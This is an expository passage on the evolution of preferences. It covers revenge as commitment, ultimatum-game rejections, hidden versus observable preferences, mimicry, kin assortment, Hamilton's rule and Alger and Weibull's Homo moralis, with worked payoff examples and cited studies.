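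In Akdeniz and van Veelen's simplified version of the evolutionary argument, each responder inherits the lowest offer they will accept, and proposers can see it. Responders who insist on 2 get 2, because the proposer would rather keep 2 than get nothing. Responders who insist on 3 get 3 for the same reason, so selection favours ever higher demands. The argument explains why people might turn money down, but not why they would settle for half. Something else has to stop the demands from rising, such as proposers who can't see them or who can go to a less demanding responder. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, makes the more general claim that people with an incentive to answer harm with harm can have greater reproductive success, even though it is too late to prevent the damage when they retaliate.

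Real responders reject low offers even though they know it costs them money. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a comparison in which people from rich Western countries demanded and offered more than people in almost all of 15 small-scale societies. People outside the rich countries also had the idea that an offer can be unfair.

If anger works as a commitment, showing it should make a doubtful threat more believable. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible*, 870 people took part online. Proposers received a written threat to reject any offer below a certain share, along with a picture of the responder's face. When the responder demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more to an angry face than to a neutral one. When the responder demanded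 half, the expression made no difference. The theory predicts this, since people already believe a threat to turn down less than half. The result shows that proposers respond to anger as if it were a commitment, but it doesn't show how often angry responders follow through.

There are several other explanations of why people reject low offers. The standard one in economics is that they dislike inequality. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, a responder who gets less than the proposer loses utility in proportion to the gap. If each euro of the gap lowers the responder's utility by 2/3, an offer of 1 euro out of 4 is worth 1 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3, which is worse than the 0 from rejecting it. An even split leaves no gap, so it is worth 2.

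A fixed dislike of inequality doesn't fit the evidence that Akdeniz and van Veelen collect. Responders reject an unequal split less often when a computer chose it or when the proposer's only other option was even more unequal. Both results make sense if rejection evolved to influence proposers, because a proposer who had no better option could not have responded to the threat. But some responders reject even when the proposer keeps the same share and only the responder loses money. That counts against the inequality explanation, but it doesn't obviously support the commitment explanation either, because a rejection that costs the proposer nothing is a weak threat.

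Alternatively, rejecting very low offers may be a mistake that selection acts against only weakly. Responders lose little by rejecting such offers, so people who do it can remain common enough for proposers to take them into account. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that the genetic version of this explanation needs unrealistically high mutation rates to produce the offers people make in experiments. The cultural version assumes that people try to maximise their payoffs but sometimes fail, yet the responders in experiments understand what they lose by rejecting.

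An experiment by Kagel and colleagues counts against the alternative explanation that rejection enforces norms that help the group, for example by moving resources to people who need them more. Players divided chips worth three times as much to one side as to the other. Under an efficient norm, responders would have received more chips when the chips were worth more to them, but they received fewer. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that a mafia boss who punishes small payments is also rejecting an offer, and no group norm of efficiency explains that.

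Habit is the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, describes the view that laboratory games mislead people into acting as they would in everyday life. On this view, people usually deal with others who will remember what happened, so they get used to refusing bad deals to protect their reputation, and they do the same in an anonymous game where they have no reputation to protect. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that in other experiments people adjust quite accurately to how likely they are to meet again. They also doubt that repetition alone would produce fair offers, because if two people take turns as proposer, each taking everything every other day is almost as good as splitting equally every day.

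An experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher found signs of both reputation and commitment. Responders demanded more when future proposers could see their decisions, so some of them were building a reputation. They still demanded more than the minimum when nobody would find out. The evidence about computers and limited options doesn't settle the matter, because a habit learned in everyday life would probably also depend on whether the other person had a choice.

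### Choosing acts and choosing dispositions

Whether selection and rational choice predict different dispositions towards revenge depends on what the rational agent gets to choose. After a raid, an owner who cares only about payoff gets 6 by doing nothing and 3 by retaliating, and so does nothing. Before any raider arrives, the same owner might be able to choose a temper and show it openly. The owner then compares 6 without the temper to 10 − 7e with it, and becomes an avenger. Selection also favours the avenger, because the avenger's average payoff includes the encounters in which the temper prevented a raid.

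The philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people should act on the disposition that they benefit from having. Under his theory of constrained maximisation, as Stephen Darwall explains it, people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in Prisoner's Dilemma situations and otherwise maximise their own utility. Someone who accepts this theory can make agreements that others would refuse to make with a person who planned to break them. Gauthier concludes that the theory people benefit from accepting is also the correct theory of rational conduct.

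In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) states the general principle behind this: a disposition is rational if we can expect it to be best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. Constrained maximisation is about agreements, but this principle also covers revenge. If we can expect being an avenger to be best for us, then hitting back is rational, even though the avenger loses 3 by it and recovers nothing.

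Parfit accepts the first half of the principle and rejects the second. A disposition can be worth having even though it leads to irrational acts, just as a belief can be useful even though it is false. In an example from Parfit's earlier book, *Reasons and Persons*, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats. What the man does under the drug's influence is still irrational, even though it was rational to take it.

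The same applies to an avenger after a mistaken raid. Hitting back can't undo the raid, and if nobody is watching, it won't deter another one. The avenger would be better off if their temper failed just this once. Gauthier could answer that raiders would have noticed a temper that fails in such cases, and would have raided far more often. That is true, but it is a reason to have had a reliable temper, and the avenger already has whatever benefit it brought. So Parfit's reply seems right about the act of revenge, but it doesn't weaken the case for acquiring the disposition.

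It also suggests that selection can produce avengers when reasoning alone can't. MacIntosh, discussing Gauthier, sets out the principle that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. If that principle and Parfit's reply are both correct, a fully rational owner can't become an avenger just by deciding to retaliate, since they know that retaliating would be irrational. They would need something like the drug, whereas an evolved avenger inherits the temper and never has to form the intention by reasoning about payoffs.

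*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on constrained maximisation, which critics have seriously weakened. The objection is serious if emotions have to restrain someone who still wants only to maximise payoff. It has less force in the indirect evolutionary approach, where the avenger wants to retaliate and has no contrary desire to restrain.

Evolved avengers also differ from agents who choose their dispositions by reasoning about payoffs. An agent that could change its temper at will would be vengeful only where raiders could see its temper, and would stop being vengeful if e rose above 4/7. An evolved avenger would keep retaliating even against raiders who could not know about its temper, losing 3 each time.

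## The same games when preferences are hidden

Temper protects an avenger only if raiders know about it. Suppose raiders know what share of owners are avengers but can't tell which ones. A raid brings the raider 4 if the owner does nothing and −2 if the owner hits back, so raiders gain on average as long as avengers make up less than two thirds of owners. Below that share, they raid every owner, which leaves avengers with 3 and payoff maximisers with 6. A few avengers among payoff maximisers therefore die out, although they would spread if raiders could recognise them.

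Revenge would be fragile even in a population that started with more than two thirds avengers. Raiders would leave everyone alone, including payoff maximisers, so both types would keep all 10. But if raiders still raid by mistake with frequency e, avengers average 10 − 7e and payoff maximisers 10 − 4e. Payoff maximisers therefore gradually increase until avengers fall below two thirds and deliberate raids start again.

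Spite does no better in the shared lake. Suppose a newcomer maximises its own payoff minus half of the other's, and a payoff maximiser can't recognise it. The payoff maximiser keeps fishing 4, while the newcomer fishes 4.5 and gets 15.75 instead of 16. Payoff maximisers can now invade the mildly spiteful population, where everyone fishes 4.17 and gets 15.625, because an unrecognised payoff maximiser who joins it fishes 3.96 and gets 15.67.

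### Why selection leads back to payoff maximisation

The same thing happens in any game if the population is very large and its members meet at random. A rare newcomer nearly always meets residents, who treat it as they treat one another because they can't tell it apart. Its preferences therefore affect its payoff only through its own actions. It can earn no more than the best reply to the residents' behaviour would earn, and a payoff maximiser with correct beliefs chooses that reply. This is the strongest case for expecting selection and self-interested reasoning to agree.

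*Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 1997) proved that when preferences are hidden, the overall pattern of behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in payoffs, whatever people's preferences are. Otherwise, some people would be choosing an action that earns less than another available to them, and newcomers who chose the better action would spread. With weak additional assumptions, the equilibrium must also be "perfect", meaning that it survives small mistakes. A population with more than two thirds avengers and no raids is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't perfect, because avengers lose by hitting back whenever someone raids by mistake.

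This result restricts people's behaviour much more than their preferences. Suppose a fisher gives the other person's payoff a weight of +0.2, but also believes that the return on effort starts at 10.4 instead of 10. Among payoff maximisers, the altruism lowers this fisher's effort by exactly as much as the overconfidence raises it. The fisher therefore fishes 4, like everyone else, so selection has no difference in behaviour to act on. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) mentions a model by Frenkel, Heller and Teper in which several hidden biases survive together because each roughly compensates for the errors of the others.

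Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when nobody can observe types, payoff maximisers are locally stable in essentially any standard setting. A population made up almost entirely of them returns to that state after a small disturbance. In a large set of settings they are also globally stable, so they take over from other starting points too. Both results require people to interact in many separate groups. With only a few groups, a newcomer's partners would be a noticeable part of the population, and harming them would lower the average payoff that the newcomer has to beat.

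*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) covers both visible and hidden preferences in one model. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, as the copiers in the lake illustrated. When they are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium (one where anyone who deviates alone does worse) is stable.

| | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
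|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Only mutual giving (2 each) can be stable | Only mutual selfishness (0 each) is stable |
| Stag Hunt | Only hunting stag (3 each) can be stable | Hunting stag (3 each) and hunting hare (1 each) are both stable |

The proof for visible preferences relies on newcomers who, like the copiers, treat residents the way residents treat each other and cooperate among themselves. The economist Arthur Robson called this a secret handshake. When preferences are hidden, newcomers can't recognise one another, so the handshake is impossible.

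The argument for payoff maximisation also assumes that people have correct beliefs about how others behave. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, drops that assumption in a game where two players take turns to stop or continue:

| Who stops | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First player, at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player | 0 | 2 |
| First player, on the second turn | 3 | 1 |
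| Nobody | 2 | 4 |

Altruists, who want the highest total, always continue. Selfish players who expect others to stop will stop at their first opportunity, so they never learn what continuing would have brought them. If a share q of the population is altruistic and everyone is equally likely to play either role, altruists average 3q and selfish players average 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they exceed a quarter of the population, even though nobody can recognise them. But their advantage is precarious, because once they exceed a third, a selfish first player who tried continuing would discover that it yields more than stopping. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises these models more generally for artificially restricting agents to Nash equilibria of their own preferences.

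### Rare glimpses and vague hints

Most real cases lie between full visibility and none. Dekel and colleagues let each player see the other's preferences with probability p. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, their conclusions about full visibility mostly still hold when p is slightly below 1, as do their conclusions about no visibility when p is slightly above 0. But an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable as soon as p is above 0.

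In a Prisoner's Dilemma where giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, even a small chance of recognition can let newcomers spread through a selfish population. The newcomers in this example are few and don't care about any outcome, so any behaviour is consistent with their preferences. They happen to give only when they recognise a fellow newcomer. Both newcomers and residents get 0 against residents. If a newcomer recognises another with probability p, newcomers average 2p against each other. This is more than 0 for any p above 0, so they spread.

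The same sort of newcomer has more trouble among hare hunters. A newcomer who recognises another hunts stag, but catches nothing if the other hasn't recognised them in return. Two newcomers average 1 − p + 3p², which exceeds the residents' payoff of 1 only if p is above 1/3. Unlike a one-sided gift, which still helps the partner, hunting stag alone helps nobody.

These glimpses are rare but completely reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that when the signal is instead almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population and blush in 55% of meetings, while residents blush in 45%. Almost 99% of partners who blush are then residents, so a newcomer who gives to everyone who blushes wastes nearly every gift.

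### Samuelson's objection

Larry Samuelson, introducing a 2001 symposium on the evolution of preferences, argued that researchers using the indirect evolutionary approach have to explain within their models why preferences are observable, instead of assuming that they are. Arthur Robson and Samuelson later pointed out, in a passage Heller and Mohlin quote, that tightened lips may reveal someone's feelings, but that both the signal and its connection to the feelings evolved. Animals and people often mimic such signals.

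A mimic of an avenger looks just as angry but does nothing after a raid. While raiders stay away except by mistake, the mimic averages 10 − 4e and the avenger 10 − 7e, so mimics increase. Once fewer than two thirds of angry-looking owners would hit back, angry looks no longer deter raiders. Mimicry has then turned a game with visible preferences into one with hidden preferences, and the avengers die out.

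Promises are more exposed to mimicry than threats are. In the trust game, an honest trustee returns 4 of the 6 euros and keeps 2, while a trustee who only looks honest keeps all 6. The false trustee gains an extra 4 euros every time someone trusts them, whereas the false avenger saves 3 euros only when someone raids them by mistake. If fewer than three quarters of honest-looking trustees are honest, trustors expect to get back less than the 3 euros they started with, so they stop sending money.

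Samuelson's objection is weaker for agents that can inspect one another's preferences directly, as some AI systems might. For people and animals, its strength depends on whether anything keeps their signals reliable.

### Treating strangers differently

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, used almost the same model as Dekel and colleagues, but let an agent's preferences depend on whom it is dealing with. Such discriminating agents can be content with members of their own population and hostile to everyone else.

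Suppose members of a population give to one another half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for an average payoff of 1. Newcomers who always give to each other could invade if the residents treated them as they treat one another. But discriminating residents never give to newcomers, who get at most 0 in nearly all their meetings and die out. With discriminating types, visible preferences therefore no longer guarantee efficiency, and the population can stay at 1 each even though everyone could have 2. Herold and Kuzmics show that any symmetric outcome can be stable in this way if it gives people more than their minmax payoff, which is the most they could secure against a partner trying to minimize their payoff.

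Reasoning can lead to the same wide range of outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics compare their result with a result by Kalai and colleagues about rational players who choose commitment devices. Each device can respond to the other player's device and punish a player who didn't choose the expected one.

Discrimination also reduces how much people need to observe about each other. Herold and Kuzmics note that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a resident needs to know only that a newcomer isn't a resident, not what the newcomer wants. That is probably easier to detect than a person's motives. But Samuelson's objection still applies, because a mimic who passes for a resident would receive gifts and give nothing back.

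### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Heller and Mohlin address the objection by letting preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each agent inherits a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A deceiver sees the other agent's preferences and can make that agent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

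In almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable in this model, even if deception is easy and takes few resources. Nobody can deceive the most sophisticated agents, and those agents can see one another's preferences. If they played inefficiently among themselves, equally sophisticated newcomers could use the secret handshake to do better.

An efficient outcome isn't always stable, however. In games where players can punish a partner, it is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the smallest value obtained by dividing each higher level's cost by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who cheats a giver gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. Suppose a higher level costs 0.4.

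- If it deceives half the time, the effective cost is 0.8. A deceiver who gives when it can't deceive averages 2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, which is more than the honest agents' 2, so deception spreads.
- If it deceives a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.6. The deceiver averages 2 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 1.85 and dies out.

When deception reduces fitness so little that it upsets the efficient outcome, no other outcome is stable either, so the population never settles. Hunting stag remains stable however small the fitness loss from deception is, because nobody gains by cheating a partner who hunts stag. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, agents with different levels of sophistication can coexist. The more sophisticated agents win more often, but their sophistication lowers their fitness by as much as the extra wins raise it.

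This partly answers Samuelson. Cooperation can survive even when mimicry is possible, provided the disadvantages of mimicry are large enough relative to its benefits. But the model still assumes that equally sophisticated agents can see each other's preferences, which is a large part of what Samuelson wanted explained.

### Choosing a partner

People who can leave a bad partner may not need to read others' preferences so accurately. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* models agents who re-pair until no two of them would both prefer each other to their current partners. It shows that selfish agents protect their own payoffs but can get stuck in inefficient behaviour, while efficient agents, who care only about the pair's total payoff, may accept a very unequal split.

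For example, suppose a job goes best when one partner leads and gets 5 while the other follows and gets 1. An efficient agent is as happy to follow as to lead, since the total is 6 either way. A selfish partner can therefore lead every time without losing the efficient agent as a partner.

Two other types of preferences do better when types are visible. "Morally constrained selfish" agents care first about the total and then about their own share. An agent of this type who always had to follow would leave, find another of the same type, and toss a coin to decide who leads, so each would average 3. "Parochial efficient" agents get utility only from partners of their own type, with whom they maximise the total.

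When types are hidden and agents see only public labels, parochial agents are the only ones that keep their advantage. A morally constrained agent may hesitate to leave an unfair partner, since the next one could be a different type and behave worse. A parochial agent gets nothing from partners of other types, so it has no reason to stay with one. In every stable outcome of the model, agents pair with others who share their label, and they behave efficiently under any label that may include parochial agents.

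So hidden preferences don't always lead back to payoff maximisation, but the alternative is hardly general benevolence. The model also describes only stable outcomes, and it assumes that searching for partners doesn't reduce payoffs. It doesn't cover the earlier period when mimics are still taking advantage of other agents.

### Can people recognise cooperators?

Robert Frank's theory of honest emotions requires people to recognise cooperative partners better than chance, even when cheats try to look cooperative. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. They put 99 people into groups of three, told them that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and let them talk for 30 minutes. Each person then chose confidentially whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what each would do, making 198 predictions in all. Two cooperators earned $2 each and two defectors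 earned $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned $3 and the cooperator earned nothing. People predicted one another's choices better than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments with 60, 84 and 158 people. The smallest found no sign of accurate prediction, but the two larger ones found some. Combining all six available experiments gave an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. At that ratio, if people expect cooperation from 70% of those who in fact defect, they would expect it from about 84% of those who cooperate.

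That accuracy is better than chance but too low to protect cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. If cooperators give only to people they expect to give, a cooperator among cooperators receives 3 in 84% of meetings and loses 1 equally often, for an average of 1.68. A lone cheat receives 3 in 70% of meetings and gives nothing, for an average of 2.10. Cooperators would do better only if cheats fooled people less than 56% of the time. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) makes the same criticism using experimental earnings. People predicted their partners' choices better than chance, yet selfish people still earned more than conditional cooperators.

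Announcing the game may also make prediction easier, because people can make promises and listen for lies. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in groups of three for only 10 minutes, without knowing that a game would follow. Each then either kept $3 or gave it to a partner, who received double. Students gave in 66% of decisions, but their partners could not tell who would give. Gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing one's arms or touching one's face, did not predict their choices either. People may therefore be somewhat good at judging a promise without being able to detect a stranger's disposition.

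### When behaviour gives preferences away

In a repeated game, people can respond to what a partner has done, so they don't have to read faces. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of players who gradually adjust their strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish learner tries a small change to its strategy and keeps it if its own payoff improves. The alternative, "fairness-mediated team learning", favours changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two players' payoffs are about equal, and changes that narrow the gap when they aren't.

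Giving lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Of 100,000 simulated pairs of selfish learners, only about 6% ended up cooperating, and most ended in mutual defection. When one player was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating, even though the other player was selfish and never saw its partner's preferences.

The team learner achieves this by changing what is profitable for its partner. Under mutual defection, the two payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But it can then cooperate more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, until cooperation becomes the selfish learner's best reply. The general argument for payoff maximisation relies on the assumption that nobody responds to a newcomer's type, but here the partner responds to the behaviour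 that the type produces.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules evolve. If players replace their rules about as often as they adjust their strategies, selfish learning wins. If they replace their rules more slowly, so that a rule's success depends on the payoff after learning, team learners regularly invade in many of the standard games. In the Stag Hunt, even two team learners can remain stuck hunting hares, because a player who switches to stag alone lowers their total payoff.

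## Cooperation between relatives and copies

When preferences are hidden and people meet at random, selection leads back to payoff maximisation because a rare type almost never meets its own kind. When relatives interact, a rare type often meets its own kind. If a mutation makes one animal generous, each of its offspring has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, and if siblings forage together, many of the first generous animals will interact with one another. This assortment is measured by r, the chance that a rare type meets its own kind. It is 0 for random meetings, 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

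Selection depends only on how often altruists meet each other, and family ties are just one source of this assortment. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms, 2002) quotes the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who pointed out that altruists might also meet because they recognise one another, or because the gene that makes them altruistic also affects where they like to live.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with assortment

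Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs to the player on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose each type either always cooperates or always defects. In a population of defectors, each defector gets 1. A rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r and gets 3. Otherwise it meets a defector and gets 0, so its average payoff is 3r. Cooperators can therefore invade if r is above 1/3.

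In a population of cooperators, each cooperator gets a payoff of 3. A rare defector gets 1 when it meets another defector and 5 when it meets a cooperator. If it meets another defector with probability r, its average payoff is r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. This is less than 3 when r is above 1/2, so defectors cannot spread in that case.

| r | Rare cooperator's payoff (defectors get 1) | Rare defector's payoff (cooperators get 3) | Result |
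|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | Everyone defects |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | Both types survive |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Everyone cooperates |

Suppose that agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Agents meet their own type with probability r and otherwise meet someone at random. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, each type can invade a population of the other, so neither takes over. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one cooperator for every two defectors, and both types get an average of 1.8.

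A payoff maximiser who considers only what its own act causes defects at any value of r, by the same dominance argument as before. Two clones who reason this way get 1 each, while two who inherited a tendency to cooperate get 3 each.

### The parallel with decision theory

Cooperation is strictly dominated here, meaning defecting does better whatever the partner does. But the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (2022; first published in 1994) that a strictly dominated strategy can evolve when pairing is correlated.

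Skyrms explains this with two ways of calculating an average, each from a different theory of rational decision. Leonard Savage's theory weights each outcome by a probability that doesn't depend on what the agent does. This gives the right fitness when pairing is random, since every type then faces the same mix of partners. Richard Jeffrey's theory uses probabilities conditional on the agent's act, which gives the right fitness when pairing is correlated, because cooperators and defectors then face different mixes of partners.

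Philosophers disagree about which kind of average a rational agent should use. The theories mentioned earlier, which recommend cooperating with a similar enough partner, are forms of evidential decision theory and follow Jeffrey. Causal decision theorists reply that an agent's choice doesn't affect its partner's. They argue that cooperating would only be evidence that the partner is cooperating too, and that the agent would get more by defecting whatever the partner does.

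The number of offspring a type leaves depends on the partners its members actually met, so the conditional average is the right measure of fitness even if causal decision theory is correct about rational choice.

The parallel also fails because an evolved cooperator, which could be a bacterium, doesn't need beliefs about correlation. An evidential reasoner cooperates only while it believes that its choice is evidence about its partner, and what it learns can change that belief. Suppose that r is 0.6, cooperators are rare, and an agent learns that it carries the gene for cooperation. The agent now knows that its partner has a 60% chance of being a cooperator. If its choice in this one game provides no further evidence about its partner, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 from defecting, so it defects. An agent whose gene directly produces cooperation would cooperate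 anyway.

If families scattered and everyone began to meet strangers, an evidential reasoner who heard about the change would immediately start defecting. Evolved cooperators would keep cooperating and become rarer over generations as defectors took advantage of them.

### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule gives a simple condition for altruism to spread. Suppose that altruists pay a cost c to give their partner a benefit b, and that these amounts are the same whatever the partner does. Skyrms derives the rule from the conditional averages:

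1. An altruist pays c and receives b whenever its partner is also an altruist. Its average gain is b times the chance that an altruist meets an altruist, minus c.
2. A selfish agent pays nothing and also receives b from altruists. Its average gain is b times the chance that a selfish agent meets an altruist.
3. The altruist does better if the difference between those two chances, multiplied by b, is greater than c.

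When altruists are rare, selfish agents almost never meet them, so the difference between the two chances is r and the rule becomes rb > c. In the earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the giver loses 1 and the partner gains 3, altruism spreads if r is above 1/3. Selection would favour giving to siblings but not to cousins, for whom r is 1/8. It would favour giving to cousins only if they gained more than 8 times what the giver lost.

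The game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has two thresholds because the costs and benefits of cooperating depend on what the partner does. Cooperating costs 2 if the partner cooperates but only 1 if the partner defects, so cooperation is harder to maintain than to start.

The common explanation of Hamilton's idea, that an animal should count r times its relative's payoff as its own, can give the wrong answer. In an example from Skyrms, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. If the players are clones who either both always cooperate or both always defect, cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation wins. Counting the other player's payoff in full suggests instead that defectors should invade, because defecting against a cooperator is then worth 7 + 1 = 8 and cooperating is worth only 3 + 3 = 6.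 This calculation fails because a defector's clone also defects, so the defector never gets the 7.

Whether cooperation between siblings is stable also depends on how the trait is inherited. In Theodore Bergstrom's analysis, which Alger and Weibull describe, the relevant r for a dominant gene, which affects behaviour even if inherited from only one parent, is 1/2. This is the threshold at which cooperation can resist defection in the game above. If the gene is recessive, a stable strategy must be a best reply for an agent who gives weight 3/5 to its actual payoff, 1/5 to what it would get if its sibling did the same, and 1/5 to its sibling's payoff. Among cooperators, such an agent would value defecting at 3/5 × 5 + 1/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 3.2 and cooperating at 3, so universal cooperation between siblings is not stable against a recessive gene for defecting.

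### Homo moralis

Hamilton's rule applies directly to inherited behaviour. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences would evolve if agents chose rationally but met their own kind with probability r. Their answer is a type they call *Homo moralis*, whose utility is

(1 − κ) · *w*(x, y) + κ · *w*(x, x)

Here x is the agent's strategy, y is its partner's, and κ (kappa) is the agent's degree of morality. The first term contains the payoff the agent gets, and the second contains the payoff it would get if its partner also played x. Considering this second payoff resembles Immanuel Kant's test, which asks what would happen if everyone followed the same principle. An agent with κ = 0 is an ordinary payoff maximiser, while an agent with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if both players did it.

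An evidential reasoner who maximised payoff would use the same formula as *Homo moralis* if it thought its partner would copy its choice with probability κ and otherwise play y. But κ would then be a belief about the partner, whereas for *Homo moralis* it is part of what the agent wants, even if the agent is certain that its partner will choose differently.

Alger and Weibull proved that when preferences are hidden, *Homo moralis* with κ = r is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently. The proof requires payoffs and utilities to vary continuously, and agents must be able to choose strategies in between any two others, for example by randomising. The main idea is that the residents already do what the most successful newcomer would do:

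1. Suppose that residents play x and a rare newcomer plays z. The newcomer meets its own kind with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − r) · *w*(z, x) + r · *w*(z, z).
2. A resident with κ = r chooses its strategy to maximise exactly this expression.
3. Since the residents chose x, no z can make the expression larger. A newcomer who plays anything the residents wouldn't be willing to play gets less than they do.

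For example, suppose that r is 0.4 in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If agents can randomise, a population of *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.4 cooperates 3/7 of the time and averages 2.10. A newcomer would average 1.97 by always cooperating or 2.03 by always defecting. The earlier mixture of pure cooperators and pure defectors also averaged less, at 1.8.

The residents only have to inherit the right κ; they don't have to care about their group or know the value of r. Alger and Weibull also note that, unless κ is 1, *Homo moralis* behaves exactly like a payoff maximiser in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players used the same strategy in such a game, their average payoff would be the same whichever strategy they used, so the moral term never favours one strategy over another.

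### How this differs from altruism

In some games, describing κ as concern for relatives doesn't change the result. If siblings fish in the shared lake and can't see one another's preferences, Alger's equations imply that each fishes about 3.64, whether they are *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 or altruists who put a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff.

Natural selection and rational choice predict different dispositions in a Stag Hunt where each player gets 3 for a shared stag and 1 for a hare. Suppose that everyone hunts hares and that relatedness, r, is 1/2.

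In a stag hunt, two altruists who both hunt hares can remain stuck doing so, however much they care about each other. If one switched to stag, the other would still hunt hares and get a payoff of 1, so the one that switched would give up its own hare without helping anyone.

When its partner hunts hares, *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 values hunting stag at 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and hunting hares at 1, so it hunts stag. For any κ above 1/3, hunting hares is not an equilibrium in a population of *Homo moralis*. Selection also favors hunting stag. With r = 1/2, rare stag hunters in a population of altruists who hunt hares would average 3r = 1.5, while the altruists would get 1. Altruism with a weight equal to r is therefore not always stable, although *Homo moralis* with κ = r is.

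If relatives can see one another's preferences, each one's preferences also affect how the other acts, as they did at the lake. Alger reports that if agents differ only in how much weight they put on the other's payoff, the stable weight is then below r when efforts are strategic substitutes and above r when they are complements. For siblings, the condition gives a weight of about +0.23 at the lake, compared with −0.2 for strangers, and about +0.77 in the teamwork version, compared with +0.33. Relatives who have watched one another for years probably know a good deal about one another's preferences, so Alger makes the same kind of prediction for generosity within families as for big-game hunters.

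### Estimating κ in people

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, looked for this kind of preference in 136 people at Tilburg University. Each person made choices in 18 two-player games: six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. They played for money with anonymous, randomly matched partners.

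One player moves first in all of these games, so the players aren't in the same position. The experimenters therefore told people that they were equally likely to have either role, and asked what they would do in each. This makes it clear what it would mean for both players to use the same strategy.

In the earlier trust game, the trustor's 3 euros double to 6 if sent. If both players would send the money, they average 3 euros over the two roles, and if neither would, they average 1.50. Someone with κ = 1 would therefore send it even if they were sure of getting nothing back. As trustee, they wouldn't care how much they returned, because the total is 6 either way. Someone who only dislikes ending up behind would send the money only if they expected to get enough back. To tell these motives apart, van Leeuwen and Alger also asked people what they expected their partners to do.

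They then estimated how much each person disliked being behind, disliked being ahead, and cared about the universalised payoff. Preferences varied widely, but most people's choices were compatible with some Kantian concern. Dividing people into two or three types explained the data much better than assuming a single typical person. Every type combined a Kantian concern with a dislike of being behind, being ahead, or both. Adding reciprocity to the model changed the estimated dislike of inequality but left the estimated Kantian concern almost unchanged.

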